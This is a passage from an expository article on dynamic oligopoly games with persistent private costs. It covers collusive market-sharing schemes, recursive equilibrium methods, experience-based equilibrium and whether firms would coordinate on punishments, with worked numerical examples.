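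When costs can change, the firms can do better than sharing equally by letting a firm that sells more today sell less later. The simplest scheme alternates between two kinds of period. With δ = 0.764 in the same example, the only firm with a low cost in an odd period gets 57.8 percent of the market then, but only 43.2 percent in the next period. Its cost is probably still low in that next period, so most of the gain is lost. The average cost falls only from 1.5 to 1.494, whereas always using the cheaper firm would bring it to 1.25. At δ = 0.854, a version with a longer memory lowers the average cost to 1.41, but schemes of this form never get it below 1.37, even as δ approaches 1. Escobar and Toikka's theorem shows that more elaborate equilibria come arbitrarily close to the full gain.

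When costs are less persistent, the firms can achieve the full gain exactly. In another of the draft's examples, r = 2.1, δ = 0.69, a low cost stays low with probability 0.7, and a high cost becomes low with probability 0.5. The lower-cost firm always serves the whole market. When costs are equal, the firms' market shares depend on earlier reports. For example, if only firm 1 reported a high cost in the previous period and both costs are now low, firm 1 serves the whole market.

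Honesty pays in this scheme. A high-cost firm is most tempted to lie when it was the only one to report a high cost last time. Claiming a low cost would then raise its expected share from 0.15 to 1. At a profit of 0.1 per unit, it gains 0.085. But it gives up its advantage in the next period if both costs are then low. The expected loss is 0.1925 if the rival's current cost is low, which has probability 0.7, and 0.1375 if it is high. The discounted loss is therefore

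0.69 × (0.7 × 0.1925 + 0.3 × 0.1375) ≈ 0.12,

which exceeds the gain. A firm waits for its reward until both have the same cost, when shifting sales between them wastes nothing. If costs never changed, a firm that differed from its rival would wait forever.

### A recursive method

Athey and Bagwell check such schemes with a method by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota, in which each player's strategy may depend on the entire public history but only on the player's latest private state. The infinite-horizon equation for belief-based equilibria gives each type a single value at each common belief. Cole and Kocherlakota allow many continuation payoffs at the same belief, so players can still reward and punish each other.

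The method works with pairs (π, v), where π is the common belief and v lists the payoff that each player expects for each possible type. Start with a set of pairs large enough to contain every equilibrium. Keep a pair only if there are strategies for the current period, and a next pair from the set for every public outcome, such that

- the next belief follows from π and the strategies by Bayes' rule,
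- no player gains by deviating, given the promised future payoffs, and
- current and future payoffs together give v.

Repeating this step shrinks the set toward the pairs that equilibria can produce. In Cole and Kocherlakota's model, every public outcome is possible whatever the players do, so Bayes' rule always applies. In Athey and Bagwell's model, firms see one another's prices and can be surprised by them, so this version of the method must also specify what firms believe after a surprise.

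To check a particular scheme, one only has to list the pairs it uses and verify that each is supported by others on the list. Finding all equilibria is much harder. With two firms and two cost levels, each pair consists of two beliefs and four payoffs, so the calculation has to find a set in six dimensions, compared with two if costs were independent over time. Escobar and Toikka consider the method difficult to use for this reason.

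### Learning from experience

Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes sought an equilibrium that firms could plausibly learn and that economists could compute for real industries. In their experience-based equilibrium, each firm keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation it can recognise. The firms' strategies eventually lead the industry into a set of situations that keep recurring. There, each firm must choose the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate must equal what the action earns on average. The firm does not need correct beliefs about its rivals' private information or about situations that never recur.

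Suppose a power company always closes a generator for repairs in spring and correctly expects a profit of 10. It thinks an autumn closure would bring 8, but the true figure is 12. Because the company never closes the generator in autumn, it never learns that its estimate is wrong, and its behaviour can be part of an experience-based equilibrium. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the company would work out the value of an autumn closure from its rivals' strategies and switch.

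A computer can look for such an equilibrium by simulating the industry. After each period, it moves the estimate for the chosen action toward the profit just earned plus the discounted estimate for the new situation. If an estimate of 10 rests on four observations and the next observation is 15, the new average is 11. The simulation concentrates on situations that recur and never calculates beliefs. Fershtman and Pakes applied the approach to the maintenance of electricity generators. Athey and Bagwell describe earlier numerical work in which Fershtman and Pakes studied a legal cartel whose members invest separately in lowering their costs, see the results privately, and can pay to verify a rival's cost.

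Other restrictions make equilibria easier to compute. *Private Markovian Equilibrium in Stackelberg Markov Games for Smart Grid Demand Response* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2025) studies electricity users with private batteries over a finite horizon. Each user decides how much to buy and consume based on the current supply of renewable power and the charge in their own battery, ignoring what past purchases might reveal about other batteries. The paper proves that an equilibrium in deterministic strategies of this kind exists and can be computed in polynomial time. Its simulations include up to 50 users.

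### Would players coordinate on punishments?

Ouyang and colleagues doubt that players in the games they study would coordinate on an elaborate scheme of rewards and punishments, because the players already struggle to estimate the state. Even without opponents, each player would face a partially observable Markov decision process, which is hard to solve.

Excluding punishments removes the behaviour that economists who study cartels want to explain. Athey and Bagwell note that Fershtman and Pakes's cartel model rules out such punishments through its choice of equilibrium, and has to take the cartel's enforcement as given. The difference in profits can be large. Suppose the two firms with costs between 0 and 1 draw new costs every month. The common belief then never changes, so in a belief-based equilibrium the firms repeat the one-month competition and earn about 0.17 each per month. They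 would each earn 0.35 if they charged 1.2 and shared the market. The threat of returning to ordinary competition forever can sustain this if δ is at least 0.77. Even the lowest-cost firm gains only 0.6 once by undercutting, and then loses 0.18 on average in every later month.

This punishment requires no estimation, so the objection of Ouyang and colleagues is weak against it. The objection is stronger against Escobar and Toikka's construction, in which the players must keep and test long statistical records. With two firms and two cost levels, the general test sorts each firm's reports into 8 groups. With ten firms, it sorts them into 2¹⁰ × 2⁹ = 524,288 groups, most of which would stay nearly empty for thousands of periods.
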